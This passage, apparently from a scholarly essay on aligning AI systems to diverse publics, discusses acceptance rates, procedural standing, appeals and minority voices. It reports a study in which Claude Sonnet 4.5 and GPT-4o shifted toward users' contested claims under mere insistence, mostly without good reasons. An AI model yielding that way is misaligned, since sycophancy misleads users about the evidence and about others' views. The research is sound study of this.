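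If people accept replies that agree with them, a chatbot that agrees with each user could reach 100 percent acceptance for every person, with no persistent minority. But nobody would learn from it that others disagree, or why.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested two models that newer ones have since replaced. They wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a contested claim and then insists on it without giving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view 73 percent of the time. GPT-4o, which they tested on 100 of the conversations, did so 81 percent of the time. Independent annotators judged that only 18 percent of Claude's revisions and 11 percent of GPT-4o's rested on good reasons.

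The figures for good reasons are low partly because the users never supplied any, so the models would have had to think of a new argument themselves. The frequent shifts towards the user are harder to attribute to the study's design, although the conversations were deliberate stress tests and not typical chats. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their standard for a good reason reflects their academic background. A strict standard might accept only peer-reviewed evidence, while a looser one could include lived experience, and they propose reporting how much the scores differ between such standards.

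Mushkani's argument is about who controls the system. People have what he calls procedural standing if they can influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about it, not only supply data. In one of his cases, participants in a community project proposed 634 concepts for judging images of public spaces. In workshops, these were reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between images, which the researchers combined by majority vote into training data.

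The trained model's images won more often than the original model's, but people often rated the two as equal. A neutral answer could mean that the images were equally good, that the picture showed too little, or that the participants disagreed about what safety means. A stakeholder who can only accept or reject an output has the same difficulty, because they can't say that the question is wrong.

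Acceptance rates can't give people standing. Suppose the residents of two councils accept and reject exactly the same outputs, but residents of one can appeal to a named official who must reply and can change the system, while complaints in the other go to an unread inbox. The councils' acceptance tables are identical, so no bound on rows or columns could distinguish them.

Su reaches a similar conclusion about democracy. In Su's example, a few environmentalists always lose to a majority that cares only about economic efficiency. They need the freedom to speak, a majority that takes them seriously, and discussion that can affect how people vote. The environmentalists can't see whether anyone has listened, so Su wants the state to set up a channel where the majority has to give its reasons.

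A defender of the acceptance bound has good answers to some of this. A developer can offer both a bound and an appeals process. A right to object can mean little if the same people appeal every time and always lose, and acceptance rates help reveal this. Appeals favour people with the time and confidence to file them, while a random sample includes people who never would. Mushkani himself warns about unpaid work and consultation fatigue, and says there is no evidence yet that his proposed audit improves results.

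Those answers support measuring acceptance, but the developer still owes reasons to people who keep losing. Mushkani distinguishes consultation, which lets people speak, from appeal rights, which require a named person to respond, and from powers to pause or veto a release. An auditor can find out which of these a minority has by tracking what happens to its objections. If people who reject most outputs file 200 appeals and get 200 identical replies, they have been able to speak, but there is no evidence that anyone had to consider what they said.
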